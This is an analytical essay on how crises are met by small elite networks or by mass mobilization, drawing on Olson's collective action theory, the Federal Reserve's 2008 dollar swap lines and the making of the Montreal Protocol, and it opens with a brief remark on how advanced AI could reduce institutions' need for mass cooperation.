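# Elite coordination and mass mobilization in historical crises, and what advanced AI would change

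## Latent capacity, small networks and mass participation

Elite coordination and mass mobilization are two ways societies respond to crises. In elite coordination, a small number of officials, experts or executives can both decide on the response and carry it out. In the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks outside the United States were short of dollars, and the US Federal Reserve supplied them through swap lines, agreements in which one central bank lends its currency to another and takes the borrower's currency as collateral. According to *Bankers’ Trust*, a study of personal ties among central bankers, the governors reached these agreements by phone or email, and often discussed them with each other before seeking approval from their own institutions. The Federal Reserve set up lines with fourteen foreign central banks, though not all of them drew on theirs, and put nearly $600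 billion into the world economy through the network.

Mass mobilization is a response that fails unless a large part of the population works, fights, pays or complies. Total war is the standard example. A government can issue the orders quickly, but it needs millions of people to report for duty and millions more to make their rifles and boots, pay higher taxes and put up with rationed food.

Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the mental work, and eventually the physical work, that institutions now need people for. Institutions could then do without the cooperation of whole populations. Some researchers fear this would lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. Advanced AI could also allow a small group to do what has so far taken a nation.

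### What a group could do and what it does

Latent capacity is what a group could do together if it had to. Exercised control is the steering it actually does. A group can have far more capacity than it uses. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) describes the stockholders of a large corporation, who have the legal power to dismiss the managers and good reason to do so if the managers run the firm for their own benefit. Stockholders rarely use this power, because one who tries will probably fail, and if he succeeds, nearly all of the extra dividends go to other people.

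These stockholders have enough votes to control the firm, but somebody has to assemble those votes. If nobody ever could, their latent capacity exists only on paper. From outside, a group that is holding back looks the same as one that is unable to act. We know that a wine glass is fragile before anyone drops it because people have dropped others like it, but we can't test countries this way.

One way around the difficulty is to count resources, such as the tax base, steel output and the number of people of military age. The philosopher Peter Morriss objects that this mistakes the means of power for power itself, an error he calls the vehicle fallacy. The political scientist Keith Dowding replies that whether it is an error depends on how one measures the resources. Morriss's warning seems more useful for crises, because the resources have many separate owners and nobody knows beforehand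 whether they will give them up.

Crises test whether groups can cooperate. Central bankers faced a collapse of credit in the 1930s and failed to cooperate well enough to contain it. Their successors faced another after 2007 and did cooperate, although *Bankers' Trust* reports that many of them were not sure at first that it would work. The same kind of group can therefore fail one test and pass a later one, so a success is evidence about a particular group, threat and moment, and may not carry over to the next crisis. A failure is harder to interpret, because the group may have lacked the ability to cooperate, been able but unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices, or noticed the danger too late.

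Some writers doubt there is much here to test. In Do the Math's *The Ride of Our Lives*, the physicist Tom Murphy argues that humanity has never steered its own course on the decisions that mattered most, and compares our situation to an amusement-park ride with an "ornamental steering wheel". He reasons that any development that gives a short-term competitive advantage will spread, because those who decline it lose out to those who adopt it. Do the Math's *Our Time on the River* (2023) applies this to grain farming. Peoples who took it up had an edge over neighbours who did not, so it spread without any collective decision about its long-term consequences.

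Murphy's claim is about exercised control, so strictly speaking it does not address latent capacity, but an ability with no record of use is a conjecture. Wartime mobilization does not answer him, because states copied one another's mass armies for fear of defeat, which is the mechanism he describes. The agreement to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals comes closer, since governments restrained something useful and profitable. Murphy could still reply that ozone was not among the decisions that mattered most, and no single case will refute him as long as he is free to say which decisions those are. The counterexamples can show only that particular groups have sometimes steered outcomes on particular problems.

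### Who decides, and whose cooperation is irreplaceable

Two separate questions distinguish elite coordination from mass mobilization: who decides on the response to a crisis, and who its indispensable contributors are. An indispensable contributor is a person or group whose cooperation is necessary and cannot be replaced without unacceptable sacrifice.

A few people can direct a mass response as well as an elite one. In total war, a war cabinet and a general staff choose the fronts, divide up the steel and set the ration, and they resemble the central bankers of 2008 fairly closely in their numbers and secrecy. Elite and mass responses differ in how many people are needed to carry out the decision. A small staff can execute a swap line once two governors have agreed on it, but a cabinet that has agreed to raise an army still needs large numbers of people to serve in it.

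Since the number of deciders and the number of indispensable contributors can vary separately, there are four combinations:

| | Few indispensable contributors | Many indispensable contributors |
|---|---|---|
| **Few decide** | Central banks arrange swap lines in 2008 | A government wages total war |
| **Many decide** | Italian voters reject nuclear power in 1987 | Residents of a threatened town turn out to build a flood wall |

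Millions of people took part in the Italian vote the year after the Chernobyl accident, but the government and the state electricity company had to shut the reactors afterwards. In the flooded town, each household decides for itself whether to come and help, and the wall fails if most stay home.

Two qualifications apply to the table. First, "few contributors" means that the response needs something new from only a few people. Central banking also depends on millions who accept dollars, staff banks and pay taxes, but they were already doing so before the crisis, and the swap lines required nothing more of them. Second, an army can replace almost any individual soldier, but it cannot do without soldiers altogether. The members of a mass are indispensable only as a group, so any influence they might gain by refusing depends on their refusing together.

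### Why small groups organize more easily

That is hard to do, and Olson's book explains why. Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and would all gain from success. Many social scientists before him had assumed that they would. The problem arises with collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed.

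Suppose the good costs *C* and is worth *V<sub>g</sub>* to the whole group and *V<sub>i</sub>* to one member. That member's share of the gain is *F<sub>i</sub>* = *V<sub>i</sub>* / *V<sub>g</sub>*. He has reason to buy the good alone if *V<sub>i</sub>* > *C*, or equivalently if *F<sub>i</sub>* > *C* / *V<sub>g</sub>*.

Suppose that the flood wall costs $100,000 and prevents $1 million of damage, spread evenly over the households behind it. If there are five households, each saves $200,000, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole wall. Olson calls such a group "privileged". If there are twenty, each saves $50,000 and none will pay alone, but they are few enough to notice who is shirking and to strike a bargain. In this "intermediate" group the wall may or may not be built, and building it will take some organizing. If there are a thousand, each saves only $1,000. A fair share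 of the cost would be $100, so everyone would come out $900 ahead if everyone paid. But assume that protection rises in proportion to the money spent. One household's $100 then prevents $1,000 of damage, of which only a thousandth, $1, is its own. It is $99 better off keeping the money, whatever its neighbours do. The same is true of every household, so none pays and the wall is not built.

Olson calls a group of this last kind "latent". He writes that large groups have "a latent power or capacity for action", which only "selective incentives" can mobilize. These are punishments or rewards that depend on what each person did. A fine for households that send nobody to the wall would be one, and taxation and conscription work the same way on a larger scale. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution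 thesis", a label that makes it sound more fatalistic than it was. According to Econlib, Olson did not claim that collective action would fail, only that its organizers must find a way to give people an incentive to join in.

Olson also thought that small groups would provide too little of a shared good. The member with the most to gain provides as much as suits him, which is less than would be best for the whole group, and the others enjoy it free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The Federal Reserve's position in 2008 was somewhat similar, since it had its own reasons to keep the dollar system functioning and supplied most of the emergency money.

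Olson cited studies such as one by the sociologist John James, which found that in a large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. US Senate subcommittees averaged 5.4 members. These figures fit Olson's theory but only weakly support it, because people keep working committees small for many reasons, such as keeping meetings short.

A more serious difficulty with the role of size is that Olson's equations may not depend on it. The sociologist Pamela Oliver offers a proof of this in material for the University of Wisconsin's *Soc 626 Interests and the Problem of Collective Action*. The condition *V<sub>i</sub>* > *C* contains no term for the number of members. In the flood wall example, each household's stake shrank as the number of households grew because the total damage was held at $1 million. If each household instead stood to lose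 $200,000 however many there were, and the wall still cost $100,000, any one of them would gain by building it.

Olson dismissed this case in a footnote as logically possible but empirically trivial, because the goods that large groups want generally cost far more than any one member stands to gain. His conclusion about size therefore rests on an empirical assumption as well as on logic. That assumption looks safe for national defence, since no private citizen would find it worthwhile to pay for an army. His assumption about motives is shakier. He allowed that altruists might act for their group without any incentive, but thought this possibility usually had no practical importance. That may be too strong, since townspeople do turn out to fill sandbags.

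### The power to decree and the power to carry out

States are best placed to supply selective incentives on a national scale, but they differ greatly in how widely they can enforce their orders. The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine, institutionalized negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the territory.

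A Chinese emperor had enormous despotic power. In principle he owned the whole country and could do as he wished with anyone in it, but in practice he could reach only the people his agents could find. Leaders of modern democracies have little despotic power but much more infrastructural power. They cannot have an opponent killed on a whim, yet they can assess and tax incomes at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850. He sorts states into four ideal types by how much they have of each kind of power. The feudal state is low in both, and the authoritarian state is high in both. The imperial state is high only in despotic power, and the bureaucratic state, his term for the type that capitalist democracies approach, is high only in infrastructural power.

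Despotic power affects who decides, while infrastructural power affects whether the many people needed for a mass response contribute. Mann thinks that too much despotic power may reduce a state's infrastructural power. He judges that neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did, though both could command on a scale that no British prime minister could. Britain was "despotically weak" but participatory. Mann makes the point in a parenthesis, without figures, and qualifies his explanation with "probably", so it is more a hunch than a finding. If he is right, a ruler who considered only his powers of command would have misjudged what his country could do.

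Infrastructural power has grown fairly steadily over a long period, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall trend. Mann attributes the growth to techniques such as literacy, coinage, standard weights and faster transport, and stresses that none of them is specific to the state. Merchants and churches can use them too, so stronger infrastructure need not tip the balance towards rulers, though it may in wartime. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), an article about the United States, warns that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends in wartime, but also describes it as reciprocal. For example, an employer who deducts income tax from wages extends the state's reach into every pay packet, but the state also comes to need the employer.

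## How central bankers contained the financial panic of 2008

### Why European banks ran short of dollars

In the years before the crisis, European banks bought large amounts of dollar assets, including American mortgage securities. They had few dollar deposits, so some borrowed dollars from other banks and investors for a few weeks or months. Others borrowed in their own currency, exchanged it for dollars, and agreed at the outset to reverse the exchange later at a fixed rate. Either way, the funding came due long before the mortgages did, so the banks had to keep renewing it.

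On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three investment funds that held many of these securities. Nobody could tell which banks had the worst ones, so lenders held on to their cash. US banks also pulled money out of their own affiliates abroad "on a massive scale", according to *Central bank co-operation and international liquidity in the financial crisis of 2008-9* (Allen and Moessner, 2010). A solvent European bank with plenty of euros could now be unable to repay a dollar loan due that week. It could sell its American assets, but if many banks did so at once, prices would fall and the panic would spread.

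Commercial banks that run short of cash normally borrow from their central bank. The European Central Bank (ECB) could create as many euros as it liked, but no dollars. The Federal Reserve could create dollars, but it lent only to institutions operating in the United States, which excluded many of the banks in trouble. *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018) explains that the Fed still worried about these banks because their need for dollars made it harder to hold the overnight interest rate steady. European banks bid for overnight dollars as soon as the New York market opened, which drove the rate up, and it dropped again once Europe had closed for the day.

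### A swap line step by step

Suppose the ECB draws $10 billion from the Fed for 90 days, at a time when one euro costs $1.40.

1. The Fed credits the ECB with $10 billion. In return the ECB credits the Fed with euros of the same value, about €7.14 billion. The Fed leaves them in an account at the ECB, where they earn no interest.
2. The ECB auctions the dollars to commercial banks in the euro area, which pledge collateral for them.
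3. After 90 days the commercial banks repay the ECB with interest.
4. The ECB returns the $10 billion to the Fed and gets its €7.14 billion back. It also hands over the interest it earned from the banks, which at 2 percent a year would come to about $50 million.

The two central banks agree at the start on the exchange rate for swapping the currencies back. If the euro has fallen to $1.25 by then, the Fed's euros are worth only $8.93 billion, but the Fed loses nothing because the ECB still owes it $10 billion. If a commercial bank has failed in the meantime, the ECB sells the collateral and bears any loss. The Fed loses money only if the ECB itself fails to pay, which would leave the Fed holding euros worth $1.07 billion less than its loan.

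Sheets and colleagues put the Fed's risk at "essentially zero". Allen and Moessner are more careful, pointing out that the borrower's currency might have fallen by the time it defaulted, and that a creditor trying to sell a large amount of that currency quickly might find few buyers. This danger was remote with the ECB but more serious with some of the smaller countries that asked for help.

The ECB could have used its own reserves instead of borrowing dollars from the Fed, but the euro area's central banks had only about $200 billion in foreign currency, and the ECB eventually borrowed more than $310 billion. Using reserves would also have meant selling US government bonds during a panic, and it would have moved existing dollars around without adding any. Only the Fed could add to the supply, which made it an indispensable contributor. The ECB was nearly as hard to replace in the euro area,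 because it knew the banks that wanted to borrow and could judge their collateral. To lend to them directly, the Fed would have had to assess many foreign banks it had never dealt with.

### From two lines to fourteen

On 18 September 2007, Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, that he had been talking with Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), about holding dollar auctions in the United States and Europe at the same time. The Fed would supply the dollars for the European auctions through a swap line. The ECB was reluctant at first because it saw the shortage as an American problem, and even after it accepted a line, it presented itself as merely passing on the Fed's dollars. The FOMC approved the line on 6 December. William Poole, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis,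 voted against it because the ECB had dollar reserves of its own. There was also concern that easy help would make foreign central banks complacent.

The first lines were small. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, the Fed enlarged the programme five times in six weeks. Sheets and colleagues give the dates:

| Date | Change to the swap lines |
|---|---|
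| December 2007 | $20 billion for the ECB and $4 billion for the Swiss National Bank |
| By mid-September 2008 | The same two lines stand at $55 billion and $12 billion |
| 18 September 2008 | Lines for Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada |
| 24 September | Lines for Australia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark |
| 29 September | Total capacity raised to $620 billion |
| 13–14 October | No upper limit for the ECB, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan |
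| 28–29 October | Lines for New Zealand, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore |

Foreign central banks owed the Fed $62 billion through swap lines in mid-September and $500 billion by the end of October. The total peaked at more than $580 billion in mid-December, with the ECB owing over half and the Bank of Japan more than $125 billion. Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz (2014), in *The Evolution of the Federal Reserve Swap Lines since 1962*, note that the swaps then made up over a quarter of the Fed's total assets. The peak of $170.93 billion given in *Bankers' Trust* is lower because it refers to a single overnight drawing by the ECB on 15 October.

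The debt shrank in early 2009 almost as fast as it had grown, partly because of the interest rate. Borrowers typically paid one percentage point more than the market's benchmark for overnight rates. That was cheap in a panic but expensive in normal times, so banks went back to private lenders once they could.

It is harder to say how much of the recovery the swap lines caused, because governments were rescuing their banks in other ways during the same weeks. Sheets ran the Fed's international division and proposed several of the lines, so he is hardly neutral, but the studies he and his colleagues cite also suggest that the lines helped. Allen and Moessner found that borrowing costs fell substantially only after the Fed removed the limits in October. South Korea's case is closer to an experiment, because its central bank lent dollars to local banks both from its own reserves and, separately,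 from its Fed line. Only the loans from the Fed line eased the strain in the Korean currency market, perhaps because lending from reserves left the country with fewer dollars to defend itself.

That October, central banks also cut interest rates together for the first time. The Fed, the ECB, the Bank of England and the central banks of Canada and Sweden each cut by half a percentage point, the Swiss cut too, and the Bank of Japan publicly supported the move. The cuts made the front pages, but *Bankers' Trust* judges that they had at best a modest effect. A lower official rate does little for a bank that cannot borrow dollars at any price.

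### Did friendship decide who got dollars?

The Fed refused swap lines to at least seven central banks: those of Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. It also set stricter terms for the four emerging economies it accepted than for the other recipients. Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore each got a line of $30 billion, but could draw only $5 billion at a time. A Fed subcommittee had to approve every drawing, and the Fed could seize their assets in New York if they defaulted.

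The political scientist Aditi Sahasrabuddhe argues in *Bankers' Trust* that personal trust between governors helps explain who got what. She interviewed Bernanke, Trichet, Mervyn King of the Bank of England, Masaaki Shirakawa of the Bank of Japan and Duvvuri Subbarao of the Reserve Bank of India, along with deputies and staff, and checked their accounts against the FOMC's transcripts. She did not have the governors' own exchanges, because their calls and emails left her nothing like the long letters their predecessors wrote in the 1920s.

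Sahasrabuddhe's evidence is strongest on how the deals began. Paul Tucker of the Bank of England and Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice-chairman, first sounded each other out about joint action while walking to a dinner in South Africa. In May 2010, with the swap lines expired and the Greek debt crisis spreading, Bernanke told the FOMC that Trichet had called him with "a personal appeal" to reopen them, and that King and Shirakawa had also called. The Fed reopened all three lines within two days. The central bankers disagreed about the crisis, and King at first opposed emergency lending because he thought it would reward recklessness. They were therefore not an epistemic community, a network of specialists with shared beliefs and aims. Sahasrabuddhe argues that they could act together because they trusted each other.

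She then argues that the same ties affected which central banks got a line. Several FOMC members knew and admired Guillermo Ortiz, the governor of the Bank of Mexico. When she asked a former official why Mexico got a line it hardly needed, he answered, "That's what you get when you go to dinner parties." Davíð Oddsson, the governor of Iceland's central bank and a former prime minister, had lost the confidence of King and the Nordic central bank governors by the time he asked for a line. Subbarao had come to central banking from India's finance ministry, and no one at the Fed knew him well.

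A less personal explanation is that the Fed, whose first duty is to the American economy, favored countries where US banks had lent more. Allen and Moessner cite research by Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha, who found that the exposure of US banks helps predict which emerging economies received a swap line. India and New Zealand do not fit this explanation. US banks had much more at stake in India than in several countries that got lines, but India got none. They had very little at stake in New Zealand, which got a line without restrictions and never used it.

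Exposure therefore does not fully explain the Fed's decisions, but neither case gives much support to trust as an explanation. Sahasrabuddhe describes no special friendship between the Fed and New Zealand's governor. Sheets told the FOMC that India had the next-best claim after the four but was less integrated into global finance. India also held more foreign reserves than Brazil or South Korea. These may not be good reasons for refusing India, but the committee could have found them persuasive without distrusting Subbarao.

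Allen and Moessner tested whether need explained which economies got a dollar line from the Fed. Across 39 economies, the size of the banks' dollar shortage did not by itself predict who got one. It did help to predict this once they also considered whether an economy had a major financial centre, such as London or Tokyo, and having such a centre helped to predict it too. These centres supply dollars to other banks when New York's markets are closed. But the same two countries remain hard to explain, because India had one of the fifteen largest shortages and New Zealand has no major financial centre.

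One of Sahasrabuddhe's examples is the dollar line India got from Japan, which she credits to trust between Shirakawa and Subbarao. But according to Allen and Moessner, the line dates from June 2008, and Subbarao did not become governor until that September. Friendship may still have helped, because Shirakawa was also on good terms with Subbarao's predecessor, Y. V. Reddy. The Bank of Japan was acting as agent for the Japanese finance ministry, though, which makes the line look less like a favour between governors.

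William Allen returned to the subject in a 2026 review of *Bankers' Trust*, where he writes that Sahasrabuddhe "consistently overstates her argument". He thinks the financial risk in a swap has little to do with the people who arrange it. Knowing a counterpart personally, he argues, reduces other risks that all diplomats face, such as the risk that the counterpart is hiding his motives, lacks the authority to deliver or has not understood the problem. Allen praises Bernanke's "foresight, courage and authority" in expanding the network, but he thinks events mattered more than individuals.

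This seems about right for the large lines. Europe's banks could not fund hundreds of billions in dollar assets, so any Fed chairman would have been under enormous pressure to lend to the ECB, whether or not he liked Trichet. Trust probably made the first agreements quicker, and it may have tipped a borderline case such as Mexico. Sahasrabuddhe's claim is similarly modest. She writes that trust sways decisions "on the margins" and cannot secure a line for a country that fails the economic tests. Even at the margins, the effect of trust is hard to isolate, because the governors who dined together at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel tended to be those with the biggest financial centres. Her witnesses also had some reason to remember their friendships as important.

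### The early 1930s and 2020

If personal ties matter as much as *Bankers' Trust* suggests, cooperation should suffer when central bankers are replaced. In the 1920s, Montagu Norman of the Bank of England and Benjamin Strong of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were close friends who arranged credits for each other and for governors they liked. Strong died in 1928. When bank runs spread across central Europe a few years later, Hans Luther, the head of Germany's central bank, needed help, but Norman did not think him the "right" type and influential people at the Bank of France disliked him. He had to turn to the French government, which wanted large political concessions, and to conditional joint loans from central banks. Sahasrabuddhe believes that the loss of the old network hindered the response to the Depression.

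Allen disputes this in a review and doubts that Strong could have done any better. The Depression discredited the gold standard and the central bankers who had defended it, and finance ministries took control of exchange-rate policy. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Board in Washington took power from the New York Fed and restrained Strong's successor, George Harrison, in his dealings abroad.

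The gold standard also limited what friendships between central bankers could achieve. A central bank that had promised to exchange its currency for gold had to consider its gold stock when lending, however much it trusted the borrower. The Fed had made no such promise in 2008. Its leaders could also learn from the 1930s, which Bernanke had studied for much of his academic career. So many things changed between the two crises that we cannot tell from comparing them how much the friendships contributed.

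When the COVID-19 pandemic caused another rush for dollars in March 2020, the people had changed but much of the swap line system remained. The Fed had made its lines with the ECB and the central banks of Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland permanent in 2013. Sheets had proposed standing lines four years earlier because, as he told the FOMC, the people who had set them up might be gone by the next crisis, and their successors would have to start from nothing. Jerome Powell, the new chairman, was a lawyer from private equity whose relations with foreign governors had never been tested in this way, but that hardly mattered. On 19 March the Fed reopened temporary lines with the other nine central banks from 2008.

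These were the same fourteen partners as before, with New Zealand still included and India still excluded. If current friendships decided access, the list ought to have changed somewhere after twelve years and a new set of governors. The trust argument could still hold if friendships determined the list in 2008 and the Fed kept it out of habit, but personal ties would then matter much less once an arrangement exists. On 31 March the Fed also let a wider group of central banks borrow dollars, on less generous terms, against the US government bonds they held in New York.

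Standing arrangements can also lapse. The Fed set up a swap network in 1962. Bordo and colleagues recount that it closed every line except those with Canada and Mexico in 1998 because the lines had gone unused for years, so Bernanke and Trichet had to start over in 2007.

### Where the central bankers needed Congress

Inside the United States, the Fed could lend almost as freely as it did abroad. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, let it lend to any "individual, partnership, or corporation" in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed used this power in March 2008 to help J.P. Morgan take over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. J.P. Morgan agreed to absorb the first $1 billion of losses on a pool of bad assets, and the Fed agreed to absorb the next $29 billion. In September the Fed lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG and became its controlling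 shareholder. *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2009), an article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, notes that no elected politician was directly responsible for any of these loans.

By then Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, wanted to deal with the bad mortgage assets themselves, which required public money. In his first draft of the bill, he asked Congress for $700 billion to buy them and proposed barring courts from reviewing his decisions. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio described his constituents' reaction as "universally negative".

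The House of Representatives rejected a revised bailout bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. Two-thirds of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats voted against it, despite pleas from President Bush and the leaders of Congress. Members shouted out the falling share prices during the vote, according to PBS News Hour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008). With the election five weeks away, Paul Ryan, a Republican who supported the bill, said that most of his colleagues wanted it to pass but wanted somebody else to vote for it. This was an example of Olson's collective action problem, because every member would share in the benefit of a rescue but would have to answer individually for his vote. The House passed an amended bill on 3 October by 263 votes to 171, after four more days of panic.

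On the day of the first vote, the FOMC held a conference call and raised the capacity of the swap lines to $620 billion. That was close to the sum the Treasury had requested from Congress, though the Treasury's plan was riskier because it involved buying assets that nobody wanted, while the Fed was making short loans to other central banks. Still, the contrast shows how much it mattered whether a decision went through Congress or the Fed. Voters could threaten a congressman with defeat in November, but they had no comparable hold over the FOMC, and most of them had probably never heard of a swap line.

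Even so, the Fed could not have expanded the swap lines as it did without Congress. The new dollars it lends end up as deposits that banks hold at the Fed, and too many of these deposits push the overnight interest rate below the Fed's target. Until September 2008, the Fed had offset its new lending by selling government bonds, but it could not do so forever. Paying interest on the deposits solved this problem, because a bank has little reason to lend to others for less than the Fed will pay. Congress allowed the Fed to do this from October 2008, in the same act that contained the $700 billion. Sheets and colleagues say that the change gave the Fed more room to enlarge the lines. The Fed removed the limits on the four largest lines ten days after the House vote.

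### Did the system work?

The rescue depended on one national central bank, the Fed, which helped foreigners largely because their troubles threatened the United States. Governments had created the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend to countries in trouble, but in 2008 it lent a net $18 billion, while the Fed lent $530 billion through swaps. Allen's review blames the IMF's procedures, which require the approval of a board that represents its member countries. Countries that the Fed did not help had to manage differently. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, for example, and its government went to the IMF. *Bankers' Trust* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who concluded that global financial governance "responded quickly and robustly" to a shock worse than that of 1929, and that the system had worked. This is a fair description of the outcome, since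 the world did not repeat the Depression, but the reliance on the Fed makes it less convincing as a judgment of the system.

Critics complain that nobody had authorized the Fed to choose among countries. Kohn later said it was "uncomfortable" for the FOMC to act as a judge of other countries' policies and banks. The Fed also worked hard to keep its deliberations private. Bernanke held his early strategy discussions with fewer than four members of the Federal Reserve Board, because a fourth would have triggered a law on open meetings. In July 2009 Congressman Alan Grayson asked him which foreign banks had received the money, and Bernanke answered, "I don't know." In a swap, the foreign central bank decides whom to lend to, so his answer followed from the arrangement, although it sounded evasive. Grayson's constituents could have learned who got the dollars only from officials in Frankfurt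 or Tokyo, who were not accountable to them.

These suspicions had a precedent. When Congress would not give the Clinton administration $40 billion in loan guarantees for Mexico in 1995, the administration turned to swap lines from the Treasury and the Fed. Several FOMC members objected that this would defy the will of Congress. Bordo and colleagues find that members had complained since 1962 that swaps bypass the legislature's control of spending, but that Congress has never seriously challenged them. They infer that Congress accepts the Fed's argument about protecting the American financial system. Congress may also have paid little attention. It was able to act when it objected to something the Fed had done. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ended the Fed's power to rescue single firms under section 13(3) and required the Treasury secretary's approval for new emergency programmes, but it did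 not change the swap lines.

Allen thinks Sahasrabuddhe worries too much about legitimacy. He argues that panics move fast and no two are alike, so central bankers must either improvise or do nothing. He adds that the Fed did consult the State Department. This is a strong defence of what the Fed did in the weeks after Lehman, because a public debate over whether a country needed dollars could have started a run on its banks. It does not cover the decision to make five of the swap lines permanent, which the FOMC took in October 2013, when there was no such emergency, by a unanimous vote after a short private discussion. Mexico was no longer included, and one of the few things members debated was whether to warn its central bank before the announcement.

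## How scientists, diplomats and firms made the ozone treaty

The central bankers of 2008 could create the dollars that banks needed, but the scientists and diplomats who wanted to protect the ozone layer did not control the companies whose chemicals damaged it. They had to get governments to restrict these useful chemicals and the companies to stop making them. That took sixteen years, from the first warning in 1974 to an agreement in 1990 to end production.

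### From spray cans to a worldwide phase-out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that the American company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's.

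CFCs are so stable that they can drift up to the stratosphere intact. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs break apart in the stratosphere and release chlorine, which converts ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops would reach the ground.

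DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if "credible research" showed a serious threat, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research. Meanwhile, Oregon banned CFCs in aerosols, New York State required labels on sprays that contained them, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer-goods company, announced that it would stop using them. In March 1978 three federal agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), ordered an end to "non-essential" CFC sprays such as deodorants and hair sprays.

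The order did not cover refrigerators, foams or solvents. When the EPA proposed further limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist them. DuPont hardly needed the group, because the public had lost interest once the CFC sprays were gone, the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

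Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. Atmospheric scientists had expected a slow decline, and they disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process had caused this one. The negotiations sped up anyway. In February 1987 their chairman, the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang, still thought the largest feasible cut was 10 to 20 percent over the next decade. In September governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a cut of 50 percent by the end of the century.

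Almost immediately, measurements from aircraft flying over Antarctica provided strong evidence that chlorine was responsible for the ozone loss. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already declined by 1.7 to 3 percent. Governments met in London in June 1990 and agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

### Shoppers and manufacturers before the aerosol ban

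American aerosols released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Emissions therefore fell about 41 percent before the ban took effect. Shoppers could have caused this fall by giving up products such as hair spray, or manufacturers could have caused it by putting a different gas in the cans, and the emissions totals don't distinguish between the two.

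To separate the two, we would need yearly sales of sprays with and without CFCs. The closest we have is an estimate for a single year, which can't show a trend. In May 1977, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) expected the ban to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans that Americans bought each year.

Firms probably made most of the physical change. The EPA told shoppers they might not notice a difference in their favourite sprays, because many producers had already switched to other gases or to pumps. The federal government tried to discourage shoppers with warning labels, but even the first of these applied only to products shipped after October 1977, too late to affect that year's total much.

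Firms had several reasons to switch. By the spring of 1977 they had a federal timetable for the ban, and CPSC noted that sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. Neither reason explains Johnson Wax's decision, which it announced more than a year before the National Academy of Sciences endorsed Molina and Rowland's theory. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the falling demand for CFCs to "consumer pressures", though they give no sales figures or surveys. A company that sells household products has reason to worry about losing customers long before most of them leave. The public therefore probably deserves much of the credit for starting the change, even if firms carried out most of it.

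Olson's theory predicts that shoppers would do little, because one person's deodorant makes no measurable difference to the ozone layer. But shoppers could give up aerosols without any sacrifice, since the alternatives were cheaper and about as convenient. We cannot infer that they would also have given up their refrigerators.

### What the treaty requires

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each chemical a country produces and consumes. Consumption means production plus imports, minus exports and any amount destroyed. A country that makes 100,000 tonnes of CFCs, imports 10,000 and exports 30,000 consumes 80,000 tonnes, and a 50 percent cut would reduce that to 40,000. A government can calculate its consumption from the records of chemical plants and customs offices, without inspecting people's homes.

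Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Without this rule, a company could have moved its factory to a non-member country and kept selling to members. The rule also makes staying out more costly as membership grows, because non-members lose suppliers and customers each time another country joins. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

Expert panels report to the members on atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. Their first reports, in 1989, helped governments decide to strengthen the treaty in London. Members can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The new schedule binds every member without another round of ratification by national parliaments, so a few hundred officials and specialists can tighten the rules.

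In London in 1990, the treaty's richer members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries, which already had ten extra years to comply. Industrialized countries had consumed more than 80 percent of all CFCs, and developing countries objected to paying for a problem they had not made. But their own use was growing so fast that the treaty would have been in jeopardy without them. The richer members also promised to make the new technology easier to obtain, but refused to force companies to license it.

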